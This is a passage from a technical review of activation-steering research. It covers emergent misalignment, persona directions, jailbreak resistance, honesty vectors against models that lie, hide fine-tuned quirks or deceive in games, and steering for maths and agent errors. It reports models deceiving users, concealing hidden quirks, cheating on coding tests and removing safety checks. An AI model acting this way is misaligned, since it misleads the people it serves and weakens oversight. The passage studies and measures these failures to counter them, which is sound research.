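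The intervention also stopped the model from learning to give bad medical advice, and Nadaf's score for that trained behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero. Developers wouldn't want that behaviour anyway, but the result doesn't show whether a model could still learn something useful from a dataset with a harmful side effect. A model that Nadaf trained on harmless data kept a perfect score under the same intervention, but that score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so it is weak evidence that the model learned its new task properly.

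Timing made a large difference. When Nadaf removed the subspace from an already misaligned model as it wrote its answers, misalignment fell by only 36% (95% interval 17 to 52%). Blocking weight updates along the subspace, while leaving the activations alone, barely changed the misalignment rate, which was 26.6% with the block and 26.7% without it.

The simple example implies that steering away from the trait during training should make things worse. If c is −2, the weights learn a shift of 6 to compensate, and the model ends at 7 when the steering stops. This seems to have happened in an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt that Nadaf describes. Steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, while a random vector of the same size lowered it. Drake and Eberstadt trained only one model for each condition, but they also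 think the optimiser compensates for the push.

Training can't cancel a cap on the projection in this way, because the cap holds however the weights change. Wu and Tang applied such a cap during reinforcement learning.

### One direction for differently trained models

A misalignment direction would be much more useful if it worked on models fine-tuned on other data. This is closest to the second level of transfer, because the failure stays the same. The data that caused it changes, but the test questions are often the same.

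Wang and colleagues looked for such a direction with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation into a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They built a dictionary of 2.1 million directions, called latents, from GPT-4o's activations on ordinary training text. They ran 44 test prompts through the original model and versions fine-tuned on bad data, and ranked the latents by how much more active they were in the fine-tuned versions. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best.

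The strongest latent, "toxic persona", is most active on speech by morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in models fine-tuned on insecure code or on bad advice in several subjects. Wang and colleagues chose steering strengths that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%. They used the same prompts to rank latents and to measure steering, so the results are weaker evidence that steering generalises to new prompts than that it generalises to new training data.

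Soligo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in June 2025 with a simpler method. They took the difference in means between misaligned and aligned answers from one misaligned version of Qwen2.5-14B. Removing this direction from other misaligned versions made them more aligned, including versions fine-tuned on different data. The directions from models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports were also very similar, with cosines mostly above 0.8.

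But those three datasets have the same format, a request for advice followed by a bad answer. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the similarity holds when the format changes. It compared directions from models trained on advice, insecure code, unpopular artistic tastes, and versions of the medical and artistic data rewritten as code.

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
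|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and artistic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and artistic tastes as code | −0.12 |

The format evidently matters a great deal. Medical advice resembles odd artistic tastes more closely than it resembles its own content rewritten as code.

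Li and colleagues then tried to repair the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own direction lowered this rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

This is the clearest failure of transfer so far, but it's hard to explain. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, so removing the wrong one should do very little. Removing it could still disturb the model a lot if the model's normal projection onto that direction is far from zero. The comparison doesn't include removing a random direction, so we can't tell whether the rise comes from something specific to insecure code or from the disturbance.

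Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, had more success across subjects. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security answers, then used sparse autoencoders to find directions that had become more or less active. Subtracting a single direction associated with megalomaniacal declarations brought Gemma 2 9B's misalignment rate close to 1% in all three subjects.

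Adding back directions that fine-tuning had weakened worked about as well. The table gives the results for the models trained on medical answers.

| Model | Direction strengthened | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Claims to be an assistant | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Warnings about safety and consent | 20.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite uncertainty | 27.5% | 1.3% |

These effects carried over to the other subjects in most cases, although the security models were the hardest to repair. Vetter and colleagues had favoured testing directions that changed in several subjects, which should make transfer more likely. They also found that how strongly a direction caused misalignment didn't predict how well it removed it. The directions that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to repair those models across subjects.

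The conflict over code may come from how each team found its direction. Li and colleagues took theirs from a model already fine-tuned on code, so it may include changes specific to writing code. Wang and colleagues' dictionary came from general text, and its toxic persona latent worked on both code-trained and advice-trained models. Nadaf's subspaces came from the original model, with identical answers on both sides, and also overlapped strongly across code, medicine, finance and sports. A direction found before fine-tuning may therefore transfer better than one from a misaligned model. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing the two on the same set of models.

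Some evidence also suggests transfer to different failures. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to cheat on coding tests, and it scored 0% for misalignment on their main test. But its toxic persona latent was more active than in a model trained on honest code. Adding that latent to the original GPT-4o made it more likely to remove safety checks and to invent facts about events it couldn't know about, but not more likely to pretend it had used a tool. These experiments caused the related failures rather than trying to prevent them.

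A developer who can retrain the model may not need steering. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reason for caution because similarly fast recoveries in its experiments depended largely on differences in answer length between the datasets. When the lengths were matched, the models could again switch back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour.

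### Keeping a model in its assistant character

The success of Llama's "assistant" direction suggests a more general remedy. A developer could keep the model close to its normal character instead of finding every bad one. The assistant axis is meant to do this, and Lu and colleagues used it to develop activation capping in January 2026.

Lu and colleagues had each of three models answer the same questions while playing 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a pirate. For each model, they computed an axis by subtracting the mean activation for the roles it fully played from the mean activation for its ordinary answers. They then kept the projection onto this axis from falling below the 25th percentile of all the projections they had collected, which is about where the average ordinary answer lies. This works only if they limit several layers together.

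Lu and colleagues' main test used 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts that try to get harmful answers by assigning the model a character likely to give them. Without steering, these succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. The floor, tested on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance across four tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using these same jailbreaks and tests, so the floor may perform a little worse on new ones.

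This is also third-level transfer, since the axis comes from harmless role-play and the test counts harmful answers. Distance from the assistant along the axis is only loosely related to harmfulness. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing the demon gives harmful answers more often. Setting a minimum value on the axis restricts both roles, which could be a drawback for anyone who wants the model to write fiction.

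The floor also helped in conversations with no jailbreak. Models tended to drift away from the assistant persona when a user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. When one user asked to talk only to the model, the unsteered Llama encouraged it, but Llama with the floor warned the user about isolation.

### Whether these directions set everything that follows

To explain why one direction affects answers about medicine, politics and dinner guests, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) propose in *Where is the Mind?* that persona vectors are "gateway features". On this view, the model already contains mechanisms for producing many kinds of answer, and its position along a persona direction determines which mechanisms it uses. The direction would have to act early, before the model has settled on an answer.

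Their main evidence is that persona steering works best in a narrow band of central layers and has almost no effect in late ones. This fits the proposal, but many other directions would probably show the same pattern, because a change near the end has few layers left to affect. Lu and colleagues' floor worked best fairly late, at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama, so "early" can only mean before the final layers.

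A character might also be set early in a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin tested this in a conversation where Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious. They edited the information the model stores about earlier tokens, which its attention blocks use later, to move its own past replies towards the assistant character. When asked who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times, while the edited model called itself a language model every time. This shows that past replies can help to set the current character, at least in that conversation.

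The earlier conversation has only a limited influence, however. Lu and colleagues found that the latest user message alone explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the assistant axis. Beckmann and Butlin found that holding the model's replies near the assistant barely changed its activations while it read the user's messages. The model seems to rebuild the character for each reply, using both the new message and the stored replies.

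The uneven effect of fine-tuning across prompts is stronger evidence against a single switch. Li and colleagues used the original model's activations to measure how far each test prompt was from the fine-tuning data. The further away a prompt was, the less evil the answers became, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. They averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the layer where the relationship was strongest, so the correlation would be weaker for individual prompts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that activations on test prompts before fine-tuning predict how aligned the answers will be afterwards.

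Li and colleagues argue that this rules out a general evil persona, because models that were only told to be evil showed almost no such pattern, with an average correlation of −0.08. But the correlation varied widely between models. In Olmo, one of the four models they compared, it was −0.66 with the evil prompt and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so Olmo doesn't show the contrast they rely on.

A persona direction could still have a broad effect if fine-tuning moves the model further along it for some prompts than for others. The claim that one direction determines the whole character is harder to defend. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona latent made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but didn't make it less accurate, while a latent for sarcasm did. Nadaf's result also suggests that the claim is wrong, since removing the subspace after training left almost two-thirds of the misalignment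 in place. The remaining misalignment may come through other directions, or removal may be a weaker intervention at that stage.

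## Lying and concealment

Li, Patel and colleagues found in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) that a classifier applied to the activations of LLaMA 7B was 40 percentage points more accurate at recognising true answers than the model was at giving them. They then shifted the outputs of a few attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention block, in a direction associated with true answers. This raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a fine-tuned LLaMA model, from 32.5% to 65.1% on a test of common misconceptions.

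Repeating a misconception isn't lying. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested a steering vector on models that hide facts stated in their instructions, then on models that lie for other reasons. They mainly used Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer model, and repeated much of the work on Qwen3.6-27B.

### An honesty direction with a boundary

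The training data consists of 50 scenarios. In each one, the system prompt gives the model a job and describes a mistake it made in an earlier session, such as missing a security hole in a code review. The affected user then asks about the mistake. Each scenario has two versions, which differ only in whether the system prompt ends with an instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The model wrote its own answer to each version, so the failing examples are lies the model itself produced, although it was instructed to do so.

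Herbster and colleagues averaged the activations over each answer and trained a logistic regression to separate honest answers from dishonest ones. The resulting direction v points towards honesty, so a low projection onto it suggests dishonesty. As explained earlier, a classifier can find a worse steering direction than the difference in means, but the choice hardly matters on Llama, where the cosine between the two directions averages 0.94 across layers. On Qwen it averages 0.80. The classifier also supplies a boundary m, the projection at which it assigns equal probability to honesty and dishonesty.

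They compared three interventions, each with a strength α:

- The fixed push changes every token: h′ = h + αΔv, where Δ is the gap between the average honest and dishonest projections.
- The target method changes a token only if p < m: h′ = h + (s − p)v. The target is s = μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest projections.
- The mirror method also changes a token only if p < m: h′ = h + 2α(m − p)v. With α = 1, the activation ends up as far above the boundary as it was below.

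Suppose the honest projections average 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the dishonest ones average 0, and the boundary is at 2. The table shows where three activations end up when α = 1.

| Intervention | Projection of 1 (dishonest side) | Projection of 1.9 (just below the boundary) | Projection of 3 (honest side) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed push | 5 | 5.9 | 7 |
| Target | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Mirror | 3 | 2.1 | 3 |

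The target method resembles a floor, except that it moves the activation well past the threshold instead of just up to it. The difference is large in practice, because the best strengths on Llama were 4 for the fixed push, 36 for the target and 4 for the mirror. In the example, a target strength of 36 would send the activation at 1.9 all the way to 22, while the mirror at strength 4 would move it only to 2.7. (The σ in the formula describes averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens, so 36 standard deviations is less extreme than it sounds.)

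### When the prompt orders the lie

The first test used 112 new scenarios of the same kind, so it measured the first level of transfer. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for honesty and, separately, for coherence. Answers counted as dishonest if they left out a fact the user needed.

| Condition | Llama honesty | Llama coherence | Qwen honesty | Qwen coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
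| Honest prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 94 | 95 |
| Deceptive prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 31 | 94 |
| Deceptive prompt, fixed push | 75 | 89 | 80 | 93 |
| Deceptive prompt, target | 77 | 87 | 66 | 92 |
| Deceptive prompt, mirror | 62 | 89 | 54 | 93 |

All three methods made the models much more honest, but none made them as honest as a model given an honest prompt. On the judge's scale, a score between 60 and 75 means partial disclosure. The mirror method closed 55% of the gap between the two prompts on Llama and 37% on Qwen. These figures may be a little high, because Herbster and colleagues seem to have chosen the layer and strength based on scores from these same scenarios.

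The scores above come from steering every token, including the prompt. When the researchers steered only the tokens of the answer, honesty on Llama reached 38 to 42, a gain roughly a quarter to a half as large. Their explanation is that steering the prompt weakens the influence of the deceptive instruction before the model starts to write. If so, part of the effect is that the model is less influenced by an instruction to lie, which isn't quite the same as becoming more honest.

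Steered models can get good coherence scores and still do much worse on capability tests. On Llama, MMLU accuracy was 82.2% without steering, 78.9% with the mirror method, about 69% with the fixed push and 65.8% with the target method. AlpacaEval compares the steered model's answers to ordinary requests with the unsteered model's, so a 50% win rate would mean no loss. The mirror method won about 42% of these comparisons, and the other two won about 9% each.

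The target method did surprisingly badly, given that it should leave honest text alone. The boundary separates honest confessions from dishonest ones, but most text is neither. On Llama, ordinary text falls near or below the boundary, so the target method treats it as dishonest and moves it a long way. The mirror method moves the same text only slightly, because the size of its push depends on the distance to the boundary. On Qwen, the target method preserved capability. Anyone using such a boundary should check where neutral text falls. Including some neutral text when setting the boundary might avoid the problem.

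Herbster and colleagues also tested whether the effect lasts over a conversation. They wrote 20 five-turn scenarios in which a simulated user asks about a different hidden part of a failure on each turn. In one, the model has published a working access key for a cloud account. All three methods kept honesty close to the level reached with the honest prompt throughout, and replies stayed coherent. Fewer than 5% of the four-word sequences within a single reply were repeats. Across turns, the fixed push produced the most repetition. The mirror method produced the least, about as much as an unsteered honest model.

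Five turns is fairly short, and a longer test with a different vector suggests that problems can build up. The team steered towards compassion in 40 conversations of ten turns each. With the fixed push, coherence declined and repetition within a reply rose from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth turn. Repetition stayed stable with the mirror method.

### Lying to win a game

A vector built from instructed lies could represent only the instruction to lie, so a better test is whether it works when nobody has told the model to lie. Herbster and colleagues tried the vector in several such settings without refitting it.

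Herbster and colleagues began with an intermediate case, MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise states as true. Llama's honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target method, 77.1% with the fixed push and 75.5% with the mirror. The target method removed about 60% of the dishonest answers. In an earlier evaluation, published on Anthropic's alignment blog in 2025, Rowan Wang and colleagues found that steering reduced dishonesty by only about 15%. Herbster and colleagues credit their better result to the training scenarios and the search over layers.

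In Among Us, a game of hidden roles, two impostors try to eliminate the crew without being found out. The rules don't specify what the impostors say, but the impostors need to lie to win. Steering only the impostors raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror.

This is second-level transfer, to another task that shows the same failure, but win rate is an indirect measure of honesty because an impostor can also lose by lying badly. Herbster and colleagues attribute the change to honesty because, they say, the two boundary methods cause no measurable loss of capability. Their own MMLU and AlpacaEval results for the target method on Llama contradict this, so the mirror method's 80% is better evidence than the target method's 95%.

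Two of the same researchers later helped build a game that measures deception directly. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four agents choose between four rooms. Three contain food, which is worth more to an agent that doesn't share it, and the fourth is a "death room", where an agent loses points. One agent knows which room is the death room, and nobody asks it to deceive the others. It can get the maximum score honestly, by warning them and then arranging to have a food room to itself. Even so, eight leading models behaved deceptively in 73% of games, often by suggesting the death room to another player.

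Casey and colleagues then gave the informed role to Qwen3.6-27B and applied its honesty vector with the target method. Deceptive behaviour fell to 0%, compared with 6% for a version fine-tuned for honesty. With 49 games in each condition, the gap is about three games and could be chance. The result is still stronger evidence than the Among Us result, because staying silent about the death room counts as deception here, so a model too damaged by steering to communicate would have scored poorly.

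### Quirks that a model won't admit

AuditBench supplies models fine-tuned to have a hidden quirk and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator questions the model and tries to identify the quirk. Herbster and colleagues gave the investigator their honesty vector as a tool, taking the vector from the original Llama and applying it to the fine-tuned versions. With this tool, the investigator found the quirk in 83 to 91% of cases, compared with 42 to 44% without steering and 35 to 39% with the benchmark's own honesty-steering tool.

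In AuditBench, the tendency to conceal comes from the model's weights, so the vector's success can't be due only to weakening an instruction in the prompt. But AuditBench resembles the training data in that both involve asking a model to admit something about itself. Steering models that have no quirk and counting their false confessions would also help, because a vector that makes a model confess to everything would be a poor audit tool.

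The success is slightly puzzling given a study from the UK's AI Security Institute. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested lie detectors on models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. The two boundary methods include such a detector, and they don't steer tokens that it classes as honest. They may still work because so much ordinary text falls below Llama's boundary that they steer whether or not the detector recognises a lie. The hidden beliefs in the two studies may also differ too much to compare, since Cooney and colleagues found that many existing models of this kind don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say.

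The vector also had some effect on a different failure, the third level of transfer. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which caused emergent misalignment and raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Steering with the original model's honesty vector reduced this to 24.2% with the target method and 20.8% with the mirror. Steering worked better on honesty. Fine-tuning had lowered the MASK score from 56.3% to 46.2%, and steering raised it to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with the mirror, almost exactly the scores it achieved on the original model.

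The results show that, at least in these cases, a developer could build the vector before fine-tuning and still use it afterwards. They don't establish the researchers' stronger conclusion that emergent misalignment "does not rotate the honesty direction". The direction may have moved somewhat, since a strong push along a slightly wrong direction can still work. The short stories in the section on coding agents gave a much weaker result for the reverse question, whether steering against cheating reduces lying.

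### A scholar in the year 1500

An experiment in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) gives reason to doubt one possible reading of these results, that the model represents the truth along one direction and uses that direction to determine what it writes.

Ghosh asked models from four families, Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo, to play a European scholar living in 1500. The models endorsed 41 to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3 to 6% without the role. Truth probes, trained to read from the activations whether a statement is true, also shifted towards "true" on these falsehoods, in line with the character's beliefs. The change in the truth direction may have caused the change in the answers, but this result alone doesn't show that it did.

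But when Ghosh removed the truth directions, the effect of the role shrank by only 0 to 13%. If the role had raised endorsement from 5% to 65%, for example, a 13% reduction would still leave it at about 57%. Ghosh also tried a probe at the position where the model gives its answer. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1 to 18% of the effect. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less certain about the mechanism, and tested only linear probes.

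A direction can track the answer this closely without controlling it if the role affects both separately. Telling a model to be a scholar from the year 1500 may change its internal representation of what is true and, by another route, make it more likely to write what such a scholar would write. The two would then change together, but removing the first would leave the second in place.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) shows more directly that a direction useful for detecting a failure may not be useful for correcting it. It used 25 prompts on which the model Minerva-7B represented the true answer internally but didn't give it. Removing the direction that a linear probe used to recognise such cases restored the true answer on none of the prompts, while removing the direction associated with the false word the model was about to write restored it on 11.

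Ghosh's result could also mean that the model uses its representation of truth but stores it in more than one place. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example. Suppose an activation stores the same value twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads only the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second coordinate, and so can the rest of the model.

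Jiang found that this happens in small models trained on simple tasks, such as counting how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang removed a probe's direction, a newly fitted probe was as accurate as before in nearly every case. Jiang then removed directions one after another until no linear probe did better than chance. As a result, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their original accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions reduced accuracy by less than 3%. The models therefore depended on information that had looked irrelevant. These tasks were much simpler than playing a scholar, but the same check would be worthwhile on Ghosh's models. If a new probe can still detect truth after the removal, then the small effect doesn't show that the answer is independent of truth.

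### Whether the scholar undermines the honesty results

The answer is probably no, for two reasons. First, the directions represent different things. Ghosh's probes separate true statements from false ones, while Herbster and colleagues' classifier separates frank accounts of a known mistake from evasive ones. A scholar who sincerely says the Earth is at the centre of the universe is wrong but honest, and a model playing that scholar on request isn't hiding anything from its user. There's no particular reason to expect the two directions to match.

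The other reason is that Ghosh removed a direction, while Herbster and colleagues pushed along one. Steering along a direction can work even when removing it changes little. For example, a model might endorse a falsehood according to the score t + r, where t is its truth reading and r is everything else that the role changes. If the role raises t by 1 and r by 9, removing the change in t reduces the effect by only 10%, which is within the range Ghosh found. But a push of −10 along t cancels the whole effect, even though 90% of it came through r.

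On this view, a push through a direction that the model hardly uses must be strong to work, and a weak one may have no visible effect. Herbster and colleagues settled on high strengths. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe recovered the truth perfectly from the activations of a model that, after reward training, never answered a rival truthfully. Adding the direction at up to 8.6% of the typical size of the activations produced no truthful answers in 1,000 attempts at any strength. Steering clearly failed to control the model at those strengths, but the result doesn't show what a much larger push would do.

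Ghosh's result weakens the explanation that the honesty vector works by reconnecting the model's answers to what it internally represents as true. The vector might instead reduce a tendency to withhold things, or make the model less willing to play a part that someone has assigned to it. Being less willing to play a part would explain why steering the prompt matters so much and why impostors play so badly, but not the results in *Four Bridges* or AuditBench, where nobody assigned the model a deceptive part.

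Steering Ghosh's scholar with the honesty vector would help to separate these explanations. If the scholar kept endorsing mistaken beliefs from the year 1500, the vector would seem to act on concealment without affecting harmless role-play. If the scholar instead gave answers from modern astronomy, the vector would have a broader effect, and a developer who left it on all the time would have to expect it to interfere with fiction, debate practice and any other request to speak as someone else.

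## Past mistakes in maths and agent tasks stored as vectors

Herbster and colleagues used one direction for dishonesty, and Astra used one for looping. Mistakes in maths are more varied. A model can drop a minus sign or confuse two variables, and there's no obvious reason why steering in one direction should fix both. Some researchers therefore keep a collection of vectors from past mistakes and look up a suitable one when the model seems to be making a mistake.

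### Going back one token

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback*, tried this on competition maths with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model. They read the residual stream at layer 16 while the model writes, and do the following at each token:

1. Compute the cosine between the current activation and the previous token's. A cosine below −0.6 counts as a "phase shift", because the activation has nearly reversed direction.
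2. Check that the model is uncertain. They turn the layer-16 activation into a probability p for every possible next token and require the entropy, −Σ p log p, to exceed 2.5. Twelve equally likely tokens would have about that entropy.
3. If both conditions hold, discard the token and restore the model's stored record of the text to its state one step earlier.
4. Retrieve a correction δ, a vector of length 1, and add 0.1δ to the activation at layer 16.
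5. Let the model choose the token again, then continue without steering until the next phase shift.

In one problem, the model had to find the remainder when 18⁶ is divided by 7. It correctly replaced 18 with 4 and worked out that 4⁶ is 4,096, but then gave the remainder as 2. The activation reversed at that point, and after the rollback the model reached the right answer, 1.

The entropy check matters because 78% of low-entropy reversals happened during correct reasoning, for instance at punctuation. Without the check, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 44.0% to 39.0%.

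### How the store is built

To collect corrections, Gupta and Kumar ran the model on 1,000 problems from the MATH training set. For each wrong answer, they saved the activation at the first phase shift, at step t. They then fed the model the reference solution and saved the activation at the same step. The correction is the difference:

Δ = h(reference solution, step t) − h(wrong solution, step t)

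They sorted these differences into 256 groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts each vector in the group with the nearest average. They then scaled each group's average to length 1, which gave 256 vectors, and reduced the overlap between them, which left 142. The paper mentions both sizes, but the model uses the 142 vectors when it runs.

The groups must be very small. Llama failed 71% of the test problems. If it failed the training problems about as often, there were at most around 700 corrections, or fewer than three per group. Averaging so few removes little noise, and there is probably a lot of it. "The same step" means the same number of tokens from the start, so the model's 47th token might fall in the middle of a calculation while the reference solution's 47th is still part of the setup. The subtraction captures that difference as well as the mistake.

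The lookup is also odd. At a phase shift, the method chooses the stored vector with the largest inner product with the current activation h:

δ* = the δ in the store that maximises δ·h

The useful correction points from the current activation towards the right one, which means maximising δ·(h_right − h). Gupta and Kumar start from that formula, then replace the difference with h on the grounds that h_right and h are close. But if the two are close, their difference is close to zero, not to h.

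Choosing the stored vector with the highest inner product with the current activation can select the wrong correction. If the current activation is (3, 1) and the right one is (1, 1), the correction should point along (−1, 0). That vector's inner product with (3, 1) is −3, while that of the opposite vector, (1, 0), is 3. A store containing both would return (1, 0), which pushes the activation further from (1, 1).

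Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions*, avoid this problem by storing each correction with the kind of activation that needed it. They sample several solutions to a problem and compare the activations of good and bad ones at each paragraph break. The correction is the difference between the average good and bad activations, and the average bad activation is the key used to look it up. They also store the average good activation with an instruction to do nothing, so that the method can leave sound reasoning unchanged.

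Their method tries a correction for a few tokens and checks whether the model becomes more confident before committing to it. Accuracy on six maths and logic benchmarks rose on average by 1.9 to 7.5 points, depending on the model, and the answers used up to 35% fewer tokens. Their definition of a good solution rewards brevity as well as correctness, so the vectors probably represent both. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) also corrects reasoning only when it detects drift, and reports scores up to 10.8% better than constant steering.

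### Accuracy and cost

Despite the strange lookup, Gupta and Kumar report a much larger gain.

| Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME, 60 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 28.8% | 79.8% | 8.3% |
| One fixed vector, always on | 29.0% | 80.5% | 1.7% |
| Asking the model to check each step | 19.8% | 76.0% | 0% |
| Majority vote over 16 solutions | 36.2% | 88.1% | 8.3% |
| Rollback with a stored correction | 44.0% | 81.6% | 8.3% |

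On MATH-500, the rollback method fixed 80 problems the model had got wrong and broke only 4 it had got right. The test problems differ from those used to build the store, but both sets come from the MATH collection, so this is the first level of transfer.

There is little sign of anything beyond that. The gain on GSM8K was under two points and could be chance, and there was no gain on AIME, a much harder competition. The score on 50 programming problems from HumanEval rose by 2.1 points, which is about one problem. Gupta and Kumar conclude that other subjects would need their own store of vectors.

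Some of the steered model's gain could come from having more room to finish its answers rather than from retrieving the right correction. The steered model used an average of 752 tokens per problem, while the 16-solution vote used 4,070, or about 254 per solution. Each rollback replaces just one token, and there were only 1.61 rollbacks per problem, so rollbacks can't directly account for the 500 extra tokens. The steered answers must be far longer than the unsteered ones.

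Other numbers are also inconsistent. The detector flagged 51 of 200 problems (25.5%) in one test, catching only 40 of the 150 that the model got wrong, but it flagged 62% of problems in the main experiment. The researchers also report an ablation with 1,024 groups, although 1,000 problems could not supply that many. They give scores such as 44.3% on a validation set of 100 problems, where a single run can only produce a whole-number percentage.

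If those validation scores are roughly right, they suggest that a large store isn't essential. Accuracy was 38.1% with 32 groups, 42.8% with 128 and 44.3% with 256, so the smallest store gives most of the improvement over 28.8%.

None of the ablations replaces the retrieved vector with a random one, which is the comparison I would most want in judging whether the store matters.

 

The model always picks the most likely token, so without steering it would choose the same one again after a rollback. Any steering that changes the choice gives the model another try at a point where it is highly uncertain. Some of the benefit of Kundu's repair of the looping model came from making token choices slightly more random, and the same could be true here.

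Gupta and Kumar found that errors were easier to detect at layer 14 than at layer 16 (AUROC 0.718 against 0.652), but steering at layer 14 gave an accuracy of only 29.2%. This looks like the gap between detection and steering that Bajwa and Poesio found. However, the stored vectors came from layer 16, so they may not suit layer 14.

### Learning from an agent's failed attempts

Errors in agent tasks are often easier to locate than errors in a proof, because the environment rejects an impossible action. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) used this in *Neural Procedural Memory* to build vectors from an agent's past attempts. They tested three small models on four simulated environments, including ALFWorld, where the agent does household tasks by typing commands such as "open cabinet".

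The agent makes 16 attempts at each training task, and the method compares them in two ways:

- Between attempts, it pairs a success with a failure at the same task and uses the activation at the last token of each.
- Within a failed attempt, it separates the bad steps from the rest and averages the activations in each group. A step is bad if it repeats the previous command or triggers an error message.

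Comparing steps within a single attempt is useful for hard tasks, where the agent may never produce a successful attempt to compare with a failed one. The method's simple rules for finding bad steps rarely flag good ones, but they miss mistakes that produce no error, such as searching for the wrong object.

For a new task, the method finds the eight training tasks with the most similar descriptions. If the successful attempts at those tasks were unusually long, it uses pairs from comparisons within attempts. Otherwise, it uses pairs from comparisons between attempts. It pools these pairs and takes the first principal component as the steering vector. The vector stays on for the whole task, at a strength limited by how much it changes the model's next-token probabilities.

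Zhao and colleagues choose a vector before the agent starts, whereas Gupta and Kumar, working on maths, choose one when something seems to go wrong. Zhao and colleagues' vector therefore can't adapt as the agent moves from finding an object to cleaning it and putting it away.

### Results on ALFWorld

The table gives the share of ALFWorld tasks that each model completed. "Workflows" are written step-by-step procedures, which the agent reads in its prompt.

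| Method | MiniCPM3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 23.9% | 30.6% | 39.6% |
| One contrastive vector for all tasks | 23.9% | 26.9% | 47.0% |
| Vectors retrieved for each task | 31.3% | 40.3% | 56.7% |
| Written general advice | 28.4% | 44.0% | 46.3% |
| Written workflows | 32.8% | 53.0% | 62.7% |
| Retrieved vectors and workflows | 38.8% | 61.2% | 66.4% |

The retrieved vectors raised Qwen3-4B's average score across all four environments from 28.1 to 31.4, while the single vector lowered it to 16.8. Retrieval may not explain the whole gap, because the two methods also extract their vectors and set their strengths differently.

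Zhao and colleagues built their memory from the training tasks and don't report a separate test on new kinds of task. Their ALFWorld percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 134, the size of the benchmark's "unseen" set, which puts familiar kinds of task in unfamiliar rooms. If they used that set, the result shows transfer to new rooms, but this is still the first level of transfer because the training tasks are of the same kinds.

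Written workflows beat the retrieved vectors in all three models, and combining the two did best. Qwen3-8B completed 89 tasks with the combination and 84 with workflows alone, a small difference for a single run. The gain was larger for Qwen3-4B, which completed 82 tasks with the combination and 71 with workflows alone.

One task shows what the vectors may add. The agent had to put two CDs in a safe but could carry only one at a time. When given a written workflow, it tried to pick up the second CD while still holding the first. The action failed, but the agent ignored this and repeatedly tried to put away the CD it wasn't holding. With the vector, the same action failed, but the agent then delivered the first CD and went back for the second.

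Vectors also leave more room in the prompt, but they don't save time at the start, because the method has to compute the vector and choose its strength. Retrieving the memory and processing the prompt took about 294 milliseconds with text and 293 with vectors.

### Lessons written as text

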